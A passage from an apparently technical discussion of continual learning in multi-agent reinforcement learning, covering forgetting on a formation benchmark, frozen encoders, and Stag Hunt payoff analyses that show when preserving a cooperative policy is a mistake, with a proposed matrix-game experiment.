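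In their benchmark, GRAFO, agents have to move into a formation. All agents can see one agent's target position, but they have to work out the others from the graph. Each agent earns more the closer it is to its own target, plus a bonus for reaching it. Under these individual rewards, agents gain nothing by exploiting a teammate, so the benchmark does not test whether they would cooperate when defecting would earn them more.

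Without protection, agents forgot the earlier task almost completely. Over five runs, agents that trained on a three-agent formation and then a five-agent one had a median success rate of 100% on the second and 0% on the first. Reversing the order gave the same pattern.

The main tests used three task sequences. One changed both the number of agents and their connections, another changed only the connections, and the third changed only features attached to the graph. Across ten runs per setting, combining existing methods with a frozen encoder generally improved final performance. EWC alone forgot less on the sequence with changing team sizes, but only because it had never learned some of the tasks.

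The same sequence shows why the encoder needs useful training before the freeze. The figures below are averages over the methods that the researchers combined with the freeze.

| Encoder | Episodes solved just after training on each task | Average loss on earlier tasks | Episodes solved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first task | 99% | 33 percentage points | 69% |
| Frozen with random weights | 64% | 29 percentage points | 38% |

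Agents learned much better with the trained encoder, but they still lost about a third of their success on earlier tasks. Starting with the smallest team also made later learning harder for some versions.

The first task could matter even more in a social dilemma. If an agent first trains in a Stag Hunt with a partner that always cooperates, the partner's last move never changes, so it doesn't help predict reward. An encoder trained there may fail to represent that move. Freezing the encoder would then leave a later action module without the information it needs for conditional cooperation.

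### When preserving cooperation is a mistake

All these methods treat a change in an old policy as a loss. In a Stag Hunt, this is correct only if cooperating is still worthwhile. The next table shows the average reward for hunting stag with R = 2 and T = P = 1. Hunting hare always earns 1.

| Partner's cooperation rate | S = −2 | S = −6 | S = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
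| 95% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Hunting stag with the 80% cooperator is correct at S = −2, but if the policy stays the same at S = −10, it earns 1.4 less per round than hunting hare. The unchanged policy would still be scored as a success on retention.

If all nine combinations are equally common, always hunting stag earns 0.27 on average and always hunting hare earns 1. An agent can earn 1.22 if it knows both the partner's cooperation rate and the risk level, 1.20 if it knows only the cooperation rate, and 1.04 if it knows only the risk level. In this example, a record of the partner is more useful than a label for the game because the risk level changes the right choice only with the 80% cooperator.

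The agent may also need to act before it has enough evidence. Suppose it faces the 80% cooperator and knows that S is either −2 or −10. Hunting stag is worthwhile on average only if the agent is at least 87.5% sure that S is −2. If the agent cannot read the payoffs, it could test S by hunting stag alone, but this could leave it 11 points worse off than hunting hare. Correctly hunting stag at S = −2 gains only 0.2 points per round, so the agent would need 55 rounds to make up that loss.

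That is a reason not to use a preserved policy all the time, but keeping one can still help. An agent that has switched to hunting hare gets the same reward of 1 when the risk falls again, so its own rewards don't prompt it to return to stag. A stored stag-hunting policy would let it try stag again without relearning the skill. The agent needs to keep that policy alongside a safe alternative and choose between them based on the payoffs, the partner's past behavior or both.

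### An experiment on changing dilemmas

No published experiment seems to have compared replay with weight constraints in agents trained through rising risk levels or changing dilemmas. Tomilin and colleagues note that Melting Pot, which includes social dilemmas, was not designed for continual evaluation. Their own continual-learning benchmark uses shared-reward tasks rather than social dilemmas. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) lists continual cooperation and risk-sensitive learning as separate research directions.

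Matrix games would be enough for a first test:

1. Train agents on the Stag Hunt above with S = −2, then −6, then −10, and then return to −2. Afterwards, raise T from 1 to 3 with S = −2 to create a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and finally restore the Stag Hunt.
2. Compare unprotected training, replay, online EWC and a separate head for each game. Run each method with and without the payoffs in the agent's input, and with and without a record of the partner's moves.
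3. In the Stag Hunts, use fixed partners that cooperate 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, so that the correct choice is known. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, use tit-for-tat and a partner that always defects. Repeat the whole sequence with partners that learn.
4. After every stage, freeze the agents and test them on every game with every partner. Report cooperation, both players' payoffs and the loss compared with the best available response.
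5. In a control sequence, replace the riskier games with unrelated tasks and then return to the original Stag Hunt. A loss of cooperation there would be forgetting.

The experiment could expose failures that ordinary retention scores miss. Suppose replay draws equally from games with S = −2 and S = −10, both played with the 80% cooperator, and the agent cannot see the payoffs. Its estimate of stag's value would settle at 0.4, so it would hunt hare in both games and lose the cooperation that replay was supposed to preserve. A strong weight constraint could cause the opposite error and keep the agent hunting stag at S = −10. Separate heads could avoid both errors, but only if the agent selected the right head for each game.

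When the partners are learning too, an experiment needs about 40 runs of each method to distinguish one that preserves cooperation in 80% of runs from one that does so in 50%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Running that many is practical in matrix games, and the gifting experiments used far more.
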